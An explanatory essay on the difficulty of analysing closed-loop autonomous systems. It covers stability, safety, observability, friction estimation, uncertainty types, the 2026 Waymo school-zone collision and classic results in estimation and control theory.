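# Why closed-loop autonomous systems are hard to analyse

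## What a closed loop is, and what it means to analyse one

In a closed loop, a system's actions change what it senses next, and so change its later actions. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room, switches the heating on, and some minutes later reads a temperature that the heating has altered. Drones, driverless cars and insulin pumps that set their own dose all work this way. Control theory is the branch of engineering that designs such loops and tries to work out how they will behave, preferably before they are switched on.

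Analysing a closed loop is hard because cause and effect run in a circle. The heater changes the thermostat's reading and the thermostat changes the heater's output, so an engineer who studies either one alone learns little about how they behave together. Even if both work correctly, a long enough delay between them can make the room swing repeatedly between too hot and too cold.

### The parts of the loop

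A car that brakes by itself has every important part of a closed loop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is requiring such systems on new cars. Its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes them as sensors and sub-systems that detect an imminent crash, then apply the brakes if the driver has not, or add force if the driver has braked too gently.

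The plant is the controlled object and its surroundings, here the car, the road and the truck ahead. Sensors such as radar and cameras produce measurements, and an estimator turns these into an estimate of the situation, for instance a truck 25 metres ahead and a closing speed of 15 metres per second. The controller is the rule that turns the estimate into a command, such as full braking, and the actuator is the hardware that turns the command into a force at the wheels. The car slows, the gap closes less quickly, and the next radar reading reflects both changes. *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) divides control systems in much the same way, and adds that the controller observes only some of the plant's variables.

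Almost all new light vehicles in the US now have automatic braking as standard. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, however, the systems still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's November 2026 release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency now proposes to delay the main deadline for its stricter standard from September 2029 to September 2031.

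### Why close the loop at all

Without a link from sensor to controller, the loop is open, and the actions follow a preset schedule regardless of what happens. A toaster on a timer runs open loop. So would a car that braked for exactly two seconds at a set point on the road, whether or not a truck was ahead.

Open-loop control is cheaper and much easier to analyse than closed-loop control. Antsaklis points out in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020) that with complete knowledge of the system and of every outside disturbance, engineers could program all the actions in advance. Systems need feedback because nobody has that knowledge, and the same uncertainty makes the closed loop hard to analyse. The amount of uncertainty depends a good deal on where the system operates. Antsaklis compares an airport train with a city car. The train runs on fixed rails along a path that is almost certainly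 clear, and most of the remaining uncertainty is in how passengers get on and off. The car has to cope with other drivers cutting in, pedestrians stepping out, and weather that affects its sensors and brakes, even if it never leaves its lane.

Many writers use this difference to separate automation from autonomy, though they draw the line in different places. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the field has no agreed definition and uses three criteria: the system makes independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, operates with little human intervention, and works in a complex and unpredictable environment. A robot in an assembly plant may meet the first two. It fails the third because the plant's operators control conditions there so strictly that they can predict everything the robot does, so the paper classes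 it as automated.

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, also considers a system's internal workings. By this account, a thermostat is automated but not autonomous because it switches between two modes under a fixed rule and its one reading needs no interpretation. Antsaklis prefers to speak of degrees of autonomy, and assigns a low degree to any fixed feedback controller. Leahy and colleagues have the most useful test for analysing a system, because it depends on whether anyone can list in advance what the system will encounter. The braking car counts as autonomous by that test, even though its decision is simple. Pinto draws a related contrast between traditional control systems, where the designers usually have a model of the plant and can put bounds on its environment, and autonomous systems, where both the environment and the goals are hard to bound at design time.

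### State, dynamics, trajectory

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future actions and disturbances, determines what happens next. For a car behind a stopped truck, the gap alone is not enough, because what happens next from 25 metres away is very different at a crawl than at motorway speed. Gap and speed together are nearly enough if the road's grip does not change.

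The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state, the action and any disturbance. In symbols, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance and t counts the steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the gap d shrinks by 0.1v per step, where v is the speed, and the speed falls by a tenth of the braking deceleration. A trajectory is the sequence of states from a given start. From a gap of 40 metres at 15 metres per second, with no braking, the states (d, v) are (40, 15), (38.5, 15), (37, 15) and so on, reaching (25, 15) after one second.

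Closing the loop removes the free choice of action. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) illustrates the general method in continuous time by replacing the action u in the dynamics with the controller's formula k(x), which leaves a rule in terms of the state x alone. The starting state and the disturbances over time then determine exactly one trajectory. Analysing the loop means establishing something about all the trajectories that the allowed starting states and disturbances can produce.

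### Three things an analyst may want to know

One question is whether the system settles, which is called stability. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines stability as the state tending to a target, set at zero, from any starting point. Another question is whether every trajectory avoids the unsafe states, which is called safety. These are separate properties, though people often confuse them. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) gives the example of an oven, where safety means never reaching 400°F and stability means ending up at the 200°F the cook asked for. An oven that rises to 420°F before settling at 200°F is stable but unsafe, while one that drifts between 150°F and 250°F for ever is safe but not stable.

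*Safety Under State Uncertainty* states that an asymptotically stable set is necessarily forward invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it. This is consistent with the oven example because the statement concerns the stability of a whole set. In the oven, only the single temperature 200°F is stable, and although it lies inside the safe region, a trajectory can still leave that region on its way there.

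A state can be safe now and still make a later violation unavoidable, as when a car is travelling at speed a metre from a wall. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) therefore distinguishes instantaneously safe states, which break no rule now, from a controlled-invariant set, a collection of such states that the loop can be kept inside forever. Only a controlled-invariant set supports a guarantee of future safety. Sifakis notes that when the environment has finitely many states, algorithms can search directly for a set that contains no bad state and that no uncontrollable event leads out of. For infinite or complex environments, there is no theoretical guarantee that a suitable plan exists.

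The remaining question is how probable failure is. Leahy and colleagues give a typical requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Unlike strict safety, this requirement allows some failures. A car that spends 10,000 such hours on the road over its life, with accidents at the limiting rate, has about a 1% chance of at least one, and a million such cars would have about 10,000 accidents between them. Estimating the probability of failure also takes more information, because the analyst needs to know how likely different starts and disturbances are as well as which ones can occur. One failing run in a simulator is enough to disprove strict safety, but it gives very little information about the failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats estimating this probability as a separate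 task from finding a disturbance that makes the system fail and from finding the most likely failure.

### A loop that one line settles

There are loops for which all of this is easy. Let the state be a single number x, which the controller should hold near zero, and let the dynamics be

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.5u(t).

With no action, x grows by 10% a step. Now set u = −0.6x. Substituting gives x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.3x(t) = 0.8x(t), and applying that t times gives

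x(t) = 0.8^t x(0).

A start at 10 is at about 0.12 after 20 steps. The plant alone would have reached 67.

The same example shows why the controller needs feedback. Suppose an engineer computes the controller's actions for a start at 10, records them, and plays them back with the sensor unplugged. If the true start is 10, the result is the same as with feedback. If it is 10.1, the error of 0.1 grows by 10% a step because the recorded actions don't respond to it.

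| Step | No action, start 10 | Loop closed, start 10 | Recorded actions, start 10.1 | Loop closed, start 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 67.3 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1,174 | 0.0001 | 11.7 | 0.0001 |

We can answer all three questions from the formula. The loop is stable because 0.8^t tends to zero, so the state does too, whatever x(0) was. If the unsafe states are those more than 12 from zero, every trajectory that starts within 12 stays safe, because its distance from zero shrinks at every step. Only trajectories that start in the unsafe region fail. If the starting states follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 5, the probability of failure is about 1.6%.

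Even a disturbance that pushes the state by up to 1 at every step does little harm here. The effect of each push shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step, just as the effect of the starting state does, so the pushes together never add more than 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The loop no longer settles at zero, but it ends up within about 5 of it. The limit of 12 still holds, because a state at 12 moves to at most 0.8 × 12 + 1 = 10.6.

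Infinitely many trajectories, and nobody had to compute one of them. It is worth being exact about what made that possible.

- A sensor measured the state. The controller multiplied x by −0.6, so it needed x itself and not a guess at it.
- The engineer had the dynamics. The 0.8 came out of the 1.1 and the 0.5. There is some slack in this: the loop remains stable if the true value of the 0.5 is anything between about 0.17 and 3.5. But if it is really 0.1, the multiplier becomes 1.04 and the state grows without limit.
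- The dynamics were linear. A start at 20 gives exactly twice the trajectory of a start at 10, so a single trajectory stands for all of them.
- A formula existed. It gives step 50 without the 49 steps before it, and its behaviour as t grows is plain to see.

As it stands, the one-line argument depends on all of these, and a driverless car in traffic has none of them.

### The braking car, with the friction given

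Some more realistic driving problems still have a simple answer if the right number is known. For example, whether the braking car can stop in time depends on the friction coefficient μ, roughly the share of the car's weight that the tyres can turn into braking force. The US brake standard (in the eCFR) defines the peak value as the largest longitudinal force on a braking test wheel divided by the vertical force on it at the same moment.

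On a level road the greatest braking force is μ times the weight, or μmg, where m is the car's mass and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Dividing by m gives a deceleration of μg, so the mass drops out. A car at speed v then needs a time v/(μg) to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and covers

v²/(2μg).

At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour), the braking distance is about 14 metres for μ = 0.8, a typical figure for dry asphalt, and about 38 metres for μ = 0.3, which is closer to packed snow. Doubling the speed quadruples both distances. The formula covers only the distance travelled after the brakes reach full force. Half a second of sensing and computing beforehand would add 7.5 metres at 15 metres per second.

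For a car behind a stopped truck, the same expression gives a controlled-invariant set, made up of all combinations of gap and speed in which the gap is larger than v²/(2μg). Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant and a car that starts inside the set stays inside it. A car 25 metres from the truck and travelling at 15 metres per second is inside the set if μ is 0.8, and full braking stops it with more than 10 metres left. If μ is 0.3, the car is outside the set and hits the truck at nearly 9 metres per second, even with full braking from that moment.

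A designer could assume the worst and have the car brake at 40 metres on every road. On dry asphalt it would then stop about 26 metres short of the truck, which the driver behind would not expect. This risk is serious enough that NHTSA, in its 2026 proposal, asks for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking. To brake at the right distance, the controller needs the value of μ for the road under its tyres, and no sensor on an ordinary car measures μ directly.

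## Variables that cannot be measured and must be inferred

Tyre friction is a hidden variable, meaning a part of the state or a parameter of the dynamics that no sensor measures directly. Most closed loops have several. An insulin pump measures glucose but has no sensor for the meal its wearer has just eaten. A hidden variable can sometimes be inferred from measurements of other things over time. Engineers call a system observable if they could work out its state from the full record of measurements and actions.

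Some hidden variables can be inferred whatever the system does, such as a car's speed from a series of positions. Others can be inferred only if the system acts in a particular way. Friction, for example, has little effect on the readings until the car brakes hard. Still others cannot be inferred whatever the system does, such as a car's position from a speedometer alone.

Whether and when a variable can be inferred depends on the sensors as well as on the variable. *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation* (2025) computes the smallest error an estimator could achieve for each variable at each moment of a simulated trajectory. Some variables were always observable, some never were, and others were observable only during certain movements. One of these required turns in heading. Wind direction was observable during particular movements with some sets of sensors, but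 never with another set.

### Kalman's test on position and speed

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability around 1960 for linear systems, where a short calculation shows whether a system is observable. In such a system, the state is a column x of n numbers, the next state is Ax + Bu, where u is the action, and the sensor's reading is Cx. The row C gives the weight of each state variable in the current reading. With no action, the next reading is CAx, the one after that is CA²x, and so on. Stacking the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n, which means that none of its n rows is a combination of the others.

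For a car with position p and speed v, and steps of a tenth of a second, the dynamics without braking are

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1v(t), v(t+1) = v(t).

There are two state variables, so the test needs two independent rows.

| What the sensor measures | C | CA | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 2 |
| Speed | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of position and speed | (1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | 2 |

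Two readings from a position sensor are enough to determine a car's position and speed. If the car is at 0 metres and then at 1.5 metres a tenth of a second later, its speed is 15 metres per second. With a speed sensor, if the car holds a constant speed, the second reading only repeats the first. A car 40 metres from a truck and a car 25 metres from it, both travelling at a steady 15 metres per second, produce identical speed readings however long they are recorded. *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, a set of course notes, reaches the same conclusions in continuous time. Speed readings do not contain the car's starting position, so a better speed sensor doesn't help, as USAFA ECE's *6-State Kalman Filter*, a teaching demonstration from the US Air Force Academy, points out.

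This test does not depend on the actions. The University of Illinois lecture slide *Observability* notes that the observability matrix involves only A and C, not B, the matrix through which actions enter the dynamics. In a linear system, the effect of a known action adds to the readings, so an engineer can subtract it and face the same problem as before.

The timing of the readings can affect whether a variable can be inferred. In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sensor samples the position of an oscillating particle at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole number of half-periods, the particle's velocity is unobservable. For example, if a pendulum with a two-second period is read once per second, a bob that starts 3 centimetres to the right of centre will be 3 centimetres to the left a second later and back on the right a second after that, whatever its initial speed. Reading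 the same sensor every 0.9 seconds would make the velocity observable.

Full rank guarantees recovery of the state only from perfect readings. If each position reading can be off by 0.1 metres, two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart can give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres per second. Taking them one second apart cuts that error to 0.2 metres per second, provided the speed has not changed in between in a way the model leaves out. The rank test also takes A as given, so its result applies to the car only as far as the model describes the car accurately.

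### Friction shows itself under hard braking

In a non-linear system, whether a variable can be inferred may depend on what the system does. For example, suppose a simplified car measures its own deceleration exactly and slows at the rate the controller requests, up to a limit of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is gravitational acceleration. The limit is about 7.8 metres per second squared on dry asphalt (μ = 0.8) and 2.9 on packed snow (μ = 0.3). The car can determine μ from its deceleration only when the controller requests more than this limit.

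If the controller requests a deceleration of 2 m/s², the car slows at that rate on both snow and asphalt, and the reading shows only that the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.2. If it requests 5 m/s², the car on snow slows at only 2.9 m/s², which gives the value of μ there, about 0.3. The car on asphalt slows at the full 5 m/s², which shows only that μ is at least 0.51. To find that μ on the asphalt is 0.8, the controller has to request more than the maximum deceleration possible on that road, about 7.8 m/s².

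*Structural Foundations of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2026) distinguishes active and passive observability. In the active sense, two states are distinguishable if at least one choice of action would make their readings differ, whatever the unknown disturbances do. In the passive sense, the readings must differ under actions fixed in advance. Friction in the simplified car is actively observable, since full braking would reveal it, but not passively observable on a gentle drive. Passive observability is the one to check when analysing a finished loop, because the controller has already fixed how the car will respond to what it senses. Friction can be actively observable even if the car never drives in a way that reveals it.

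Real tyres begin to slip slightly well before they reach their friction limit, turning slower than the road passes beneath them, and the amount of slip for a given force varies with the surface. An estimator could in principle use the slope of force against slip to tell asphalt from snow during gentle driving. In *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, Ojala (2026) reviews attempts to do this and finds that the slope is noisy unless the tyre force is large, and that it does not always change with the friction limit when the surface changes. Most published methods therefore don't rely on it, and friction remains only weakly observable until the tyre reaches its peak force.

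Ojala also measured the errors this causes, in a simulation of a sedan driving over patches of differing friction. The simulation included sharp acceleration, braking and steering because friction would otherwise have been unobservable. Four estimators of a common type, which continuously update their friction estimate using a tyre model, had average errors of 0.26 to 0.29, more than half the difference between dry asphalt and packed snow. Versions of the same estimators that ignored a tyre whenever its slip was too small to distinguish from noise had average errors of 0.10 to 0.14. They did better because they excluded data from gentle driving, which had made the estimates less accurate.

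The ordinary estimators' overconfidence is more worrying than their average error. Each gave a range that should have contained the true friction about 68% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 8% to 38% of the time. A controller that relied on them would have used wrong limits on friction for most of the drive. Ojala's own method did best, with an average error of 0.05, but it works on a recording after the drive is over, so it can't help the car that made the recording. If cars share data, it can be used to warn the next car about a slippery bend. Ojala expects the method to do worse on ordinary driving, which rarely takes the tyres to their limit.

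Steering has the same difficulty. In the tyre model of *IMU-Centric Moving Horizon Estimation for Lateral Dynamics Estimation* (2026), the effect of an axle's grip on the measured sideways acceleration is proportional to sin(Bα), where B is a tyre constant and α is the slip angle, the angle between the direction a wheel points and the direction it travels. On a straight road α is zero, so a change in grip does not affect the measured acceleration. The method can separate the grip of the front and rear axles only when both are slipping by more than a negligible amount.

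*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates friction as the largest traction the car has so far achieved without slipping. This should be close to the true value for a racing car, which spends its time near the limit of grip. The estimate would usually be too low for a family car, because it is rarely driven near that limit.

One remedy is to act in order to learn, for instance by braking hard for a moment on an empty road to estimate friction. *An observability result related to active sensing* (2022) studies this mathematically and in animals, which expend energy on movements that seem to serve their senses more than their immediate goal. It finds that in some non-linear systems the control signal may need to include extra movement purely for estimation, and that this can conflict with the task. A passenger car that braked hard every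 few hundred metres would estimate friction very well, but it would risk being hit from behind.

### Ten dry readings

A car might instead have a sensor pointed at the road surface. Such sensors are sometimes wrong, so the result is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given all measurements so far.

Suppose that 5% of road stretches on a winter morning are icy, and that the sensor reads "dry" on 98% of dry stretches and 20% of icy ones. Out of 10,000 stretches, it would read "dry" on 100 of the 500 icy ones and 9,310 of the 9,500 dry ones. The probability of ice after one "dry" reading is therefore 100 out of 9,410, or about 1.1%.

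A 1.1% chance of ice is still high for a car that is about to rely on its brakes, so the designer has the sensor take ten readings. If the errors are independent, each dry reading multiplies the odds of ice by 0.20/0.98, or about 0.2, and ten dry readings reduce the odds from 1:19 to about 1:150 million. If all the errors have a single cause, such as a kind of clear ice that looks to the sensor like bare asphalt, ten readings give no more information than one, and the probability of ice is still 1.1%.

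Cases in between are closer to the pessimistic end than one might expect.

| Why the sensor misses ice | Probability of ice after ten dry readings |
|---|---|
| Every error is independent | 1 in 150 million |
| 1% of icy roads fool it every time; other errors are independent | 1 in 1,550 |
| 10% of icy roads fool it every time; other errors are independent | 1 in 156 |
| All ten readings share one cause of error | 1 in 94 |

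In every row, the sensor misses ice on 20% of single readings, so a test that takes one reading per road cannot show which row applies. The ten dry readings cannot show this either, because a dry road would produce much the same run under any of these assumptions. To find out, someone has to take repeated readings on each of many icy roads and check whether the errors cluster. Until then, the figure of 1 in 150 million depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are independent.

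### Lack of knowledge, or chance

The difference between the top and bottom rows is close to the distinction engineers and statisticians draw between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and under a given model it remains however much anyone learns. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies of computer-controlled physical systems, classes sensor noise and gusts of wind as aleatoric, and the friction coefficient as epistemic because designers know it only approximately.

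The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Khan and colleagues themselves classify uncertainty about the environment as both. Varying weather or traffic is aleatoric, but the same conditions are a source of epistemic uncertainty if the designers modelled them badly or tested them too little. The literature also disagrees about hidden variables. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* classifies missing measurements as aleatoric, together with chaos and irregular timing. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, treats hidden states and imprecisely known parameters as epistemic and reserves "aleatoric" for uncertainty that further observation cannot reduce, such as random disturbances from outside.

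The survey and Abate classify the uncertainty differently because their definitions differ. The survey defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to what the robot's sensors can observe, so it treats those sensors as fixed and a missing measurement as unavailable. Abate asks whether further information could reduce the uncertainty in principle, and an extra sensor would provide that information. Uncertainty about the friction under a gently driven car is therefore aleatoric for the car as built, but epistemic for an engineer who could add a sensor or order a test brake.

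Treating a fixed unknown as chance affects calculations, because people usually model chance as a fresh draw each time. Fresh draws average out, but a fixed unknown does not, however often the system encounters it. Suppose an engineer assigns a 1% probability to a car underestimating its stopping distance, and the manufacturer sells a million cars. If each car's error is a separate draw, about 10,000 cars will almost certainly have the fault. If the 1% expresses doubt about one software constant that all the cars share, there is a 99% chance that no car has the fault and a 1% chance that all million do. The expected number of faulty cars is 10,000 in both cases, but a fault in every car is a realistic possibility only in the second.

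Abate's classification is the better default for a safety argument because it does not encourage analysts to average over a fixed quantity. Its drawback is excessive caution, like braking for snow on every road. An analyst who assigns no probabilities to friction may have to allow for coefficients as low as 0.1, roughly that of ice, which gives a braking distance of 115 metres from 15 metres per second.

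### A child behind an SUV

Some variables do not appear in the record until it is nearly too late. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an unoccupied driverless Jaguar operated by Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account so far is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

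Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved towards its front, and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the tall SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph zone. The road was dry and the weather clear. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

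The NTSB gives no impact speed and has not yet determined a probable cause. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also reports that, according to Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the 17 mph as given and starts when the girl comes into view, so it measures how well the car reacted but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for passing the queue.

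Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. A November 2026 Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the investigation but no outcome.

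By a rough calculation, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.8 and full braking, a car slows from 17 mph to 6 mph in about 3.2 metres and stops in about 3.7 metres. From 15 mph, it stops in about 2.9 metres. If Waymo's impact speed is right, driving 2 mph slower before the girl appeared could have been enough to avoid hitting her, but nobody has published the friction or the braking record needed to check this.

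While the SUV blocked the view, the car's sensors would have given the same readings with or without a child behind it, so no filter could have recovered her position from them. A different path might have opened a line of sight, but she was unobservable from the path the car took. The car could still have estimated the probability that a child was in any of the gaps between the vehicles, based on the school, the hour and the row of stopped traffic. NHTSA's question is essentially how high that probability should have been and what speed it called for.

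Assuming the worst avoids the need to choose a probability. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) does this for a road user that the car has seen and then lost sight of. The method first computes everywhere the road user could have reached by each later moment. It then finds the states from which the car can stay clear of all those places without seeing the road user again. In the paper's example, the road user is a cat. A car that may lose sight of the cat has to go round every spot the cat could have reached, whereas a car that counts on continuing to see it can plan to pass through such a spot.

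The guarantee holds under the model's assumptions, but it requires a known starting position. If someone last seen a second ago can run at most 3 metres per second, she is within 3 metres of that place. Nobody had seen the girl in Santa Monica, so to cover her, an analyst would have had to assume that a child was about to run out of every gap in the queue.

### What other people intend

If the girl had been standing in full view on the kerb, her position and speed would have been easy to measure, but they would not have determined what happened next. Two pedestrians can stand motionless on the same spot, and one steps into the road while the other waits. Position and speed therefore don't meet the definition of state on their own, and whatever makes the two pedestrians act differently is a hidden variable.

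Intentions are harder to infer than friction. A test wheel can measure friction directly, at least in principle, but all the evidence about an intention is indirect, such as a glance, a turned shoulder or a step towards the edge. An intention can also change in a moment with no outward sign. Testing an intention can itself change it, since a car that slows down to see whether a pedestrian will cross gives her a reason to cross, whereas a brake test has little effect on the road's friction.

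Variables that must be inferred, such as a pedestrian's intention, can be hard to classify as epistemic or aleatoric. If she has already decided what to do, the uncertainty is epistemic because there is a fact to find out, but if she is undecided, that fact does not exist yet. Abate uses a further category, non-determinism, for signals from the environment to which the model assigns no probabilities, including the choices of other agents. The analyst can then assume that an adversary makes those choices, as Laine and colleagues do when they assume that the unseen party moves in whatever way is worst for the car.

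This pessimism can force a car to drive much more slowly. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 metre from the lane and could run at 3 metres per second, reaching the car's path in a third of a second. A car travelling at 15 metres per second on dry asphalt covers 5 metres in that time and needs about 14 metres to stop. If she sets off while the car is between 5 and 14 metres away, it can neither pass before she reaches the lane nor stop before it reaches her. To rule this out, the car must slow to about 5.2 metres per second, or 19 kilometres an hour. Accounting for the car's length and reaction time would lower that figure further.

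A car that assumed anyone on the kerb might step into the road would have to pass every pedestrian slowly enough to stop in time. Human drivers go by at 50 because they judge, nearly always correctly, that the person will stay on the kerb. A driverless car that keeps up with them relies on the same kind of judgement, so a proof that it is safe must assume how often that judgement is wrong.

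## Acting on an estimate

The one-line loop x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) held because the controller multiplied the true state by −0.6. In practice, a controller multiplies an estimate of the state, so any error in the estimate affects the action and, through it, the plant.

Suppose the sensor always reads too high by an amount e. The controller then sets u = −0.6(x + e), and substituting this into x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + 0.5u(t) gives

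x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) − 0.3e.

The state stops changing when x(t+1) equals x(t), which requires 0.2x = −0.3e, or x = −1.5e. If the sensor reads 2 too high, the state settles at −3 instead of zero, an error 1.5 times as large as the sensor's. A stronger controller would reduce this factor, but no multiplier that keeps the loop stable brings it below 1.05.

The fault cannot be detected from the readings. An accurate sensor would give the same readings at all times, including −1 at rest, if something were pushing the plant down by 0.2 at every step. But the true state at rest is −3 with the faulty sensor and −1 with the accurate one. If the unsafe region began at −2, the plant would be safe in one case and unsafe in the other.

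A constant error moves the resting point and leaves the loop stable, but an error that grows with the state can make it unstable. If the sensor reports only a quarter of the true value, the multiplier becomes 1.1 − 0.075 = 1.025, and the state grows without limit.

### When estimator and controller can be designed apart

An estimator can do better than pass on the latest reading. A common design runs a copy of the plant's model alongside the plant and corrects it with each reading y:

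x̂(t+1) = 1.1x̂(t) + 0.5u(t) + 0.6(y(t) − x̂(t)).

Here x̂ is the estimate. If the sensor is accurate, subtracting the plant's equation from the estimator's shows that the estimation error halves at every step. The action u cancels because 0.5u appears in both equations. Each step still multiplies the state by 0.8, but also adds −0.3 times the estimation error, which shrinks towards zero. Two engineers could therefore have chosen the state's factor of 0.8 and the error's factor of 0.5 independently.

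The separation theorem is a stronger result, about the best possible design. It applies to linear dynamics and sensors, Gaussian noise (random errors that follow the bell curve), and a quadratic cost, which adds up weighted squares of the state and the action. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) explains that the optimal controller applies the same multipliers to the average of the belief as it would to a perfectly measured state. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the controller treats its estimate as if it were certain. The estimator and the controller can therefore be designed separately and still be optimal together. Separation also holds when the noise is not Gaussian, although the best estimator is then no longer linear.

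This is the strongest argument that estimation and control can be separated, but it depends on the model being right. The action dropped out of the estimation error only because the estimator's coefficient of 0.5 matched the plant's. If the plant's true coefficient is 0.6, a term of −0.1u remains in the error, so the actions disturb the estimate that later actions depend on.

In the 1970s, it was an open question how much disagreement such a loop could tolerate. When the whole state is measured, the optimal linear-quadratic controller has a guaranteed margin, so the loop stays stable even if the actuator is only half as strong as modelled. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin is guaranteed once an estimator is in the loop.

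The proof is a counterexample with two state variables and one noisy sensor. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost function and σ the assumed strength of the disturbances, and define f = 2 + √(4+q) and d = 2 + √(4+σ). Each choice of q and σ gives a controller that is optimal for its model, but the loop is unstable if the actuator is stronger than modelled by a fraction of more than 1/(fd). When q and σ are both 60, f and d are both 10, so the loop is unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong. When q and σ are both 9,600, the margin falls to 0.01%.

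Doyle also points out that designers had been raising the assumed disturbance, or reducing the penalty on control effort, believing this made their loops less sensitive. In the counterexample, both changes shrink the margin. Many such designs are robust, but the engineer has to check each one because optimality does not guarantee robustness.

### Actions that change what will be known

In a linear system with a known model, the controller's actions do not affect the accuracy of its state estimate. In other systems, an action can change both the state and what the controller will later know about it. For example, braking hard slows a car and also reveals the friction under its tyres. The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this the dual effect in the early 1960s.

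Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, worked out how much the dual effect can be worth in a problem with only two steps. The dynamics are

x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + b·u(t) + 3.5 + noise,

starting from zero, and the controller pays for the squares of the state and, at a lower rate, of its actions. It measures x perfectly but does not know b, the strength of its own actuator. In one case b has an average of zero and a variance of 0.5, so an action is as likely to push the state up as down.

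A certainty-equivalent controller replaces b with its average. With that value, acting would add to the cost without achieving anything, so the controller does nothing. The state then moves the same way whatever b is, so the controller learns nothing about b and does nothing again at the second step. The average cost is 24.10. The best first action is 1.67. It pushes the state the wrong way half the time, but the resulting movement reveals roughly what b is. The second action uses this estimate, and the average cost falls to 17.60.

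Uncertainty can also make a smaller action better, because a large input through a poorly known actuator has a very uncertain result. When the average of b is −0.5 and the rest of the problem is unchanged, the certainty-equivalent controller's first action is 5.30, with a cost of 17.18. The best first action is 2.46, with a cost of 12.50. Bar-Shalom and Tse call the two effects of uncertainty probing and caution, and found that caution dominated in six of their seven cases. None of the practical algorithms they compared was best in every case. The problem had only two steps and one unknown number, but to find the optimum they simulated 10,000 runs for each candidate first action.

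In 1974 the same two researchers published a theorem for systems with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and any kind of sensor. It stated that certainty equivalence is optimal if and only if actions have no dual effect. The "if" half holds, so when actions have no dual effect, the engineer can separate the two designs. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in the proof of the "only if" half and gave a counterexample. In it, the sensor returns nothing at odd steps and only the sign of the state at even steps. Pushing the state far to one side makes the next sign predictable and so uninformative, which is a dual effect. Yet the certainty-equivalent action at that point is zero, which also keeps the sign as informative as possible, so the controller is optimal even though it ignores the effect.

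### The belief as the state

A controller can handle caution, probing and everything else that follows from not knowing the state by treating its belief as the state. It can't see the hidden variables, but it can compute its own belief exactly if it has a correct model. The present belief and the next action determine the probability of each possible reading, and each reading then determines the next belief. The belief therefore meets the definition of a state, and the hidden variables no longer need separate treatment.

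The drawback is that the number of probabilities in a belief grows exponentially with the number of hidden variables. Ten hidden yes-or-no variables, such as whether each of ten gaps in a queue of cars conceals a child, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A belief assigns a probability to each combination, and since the probabilities add up to 1, it takes 1,023 numbers to specify. With twenty variables, it takes 1,048,575. Even if the controller rounded every probability to a multiple of a tenth, ten variables would allow about 4 × 10²³ different beliefs, and a complete plan has to say what to do in each one that might arise.

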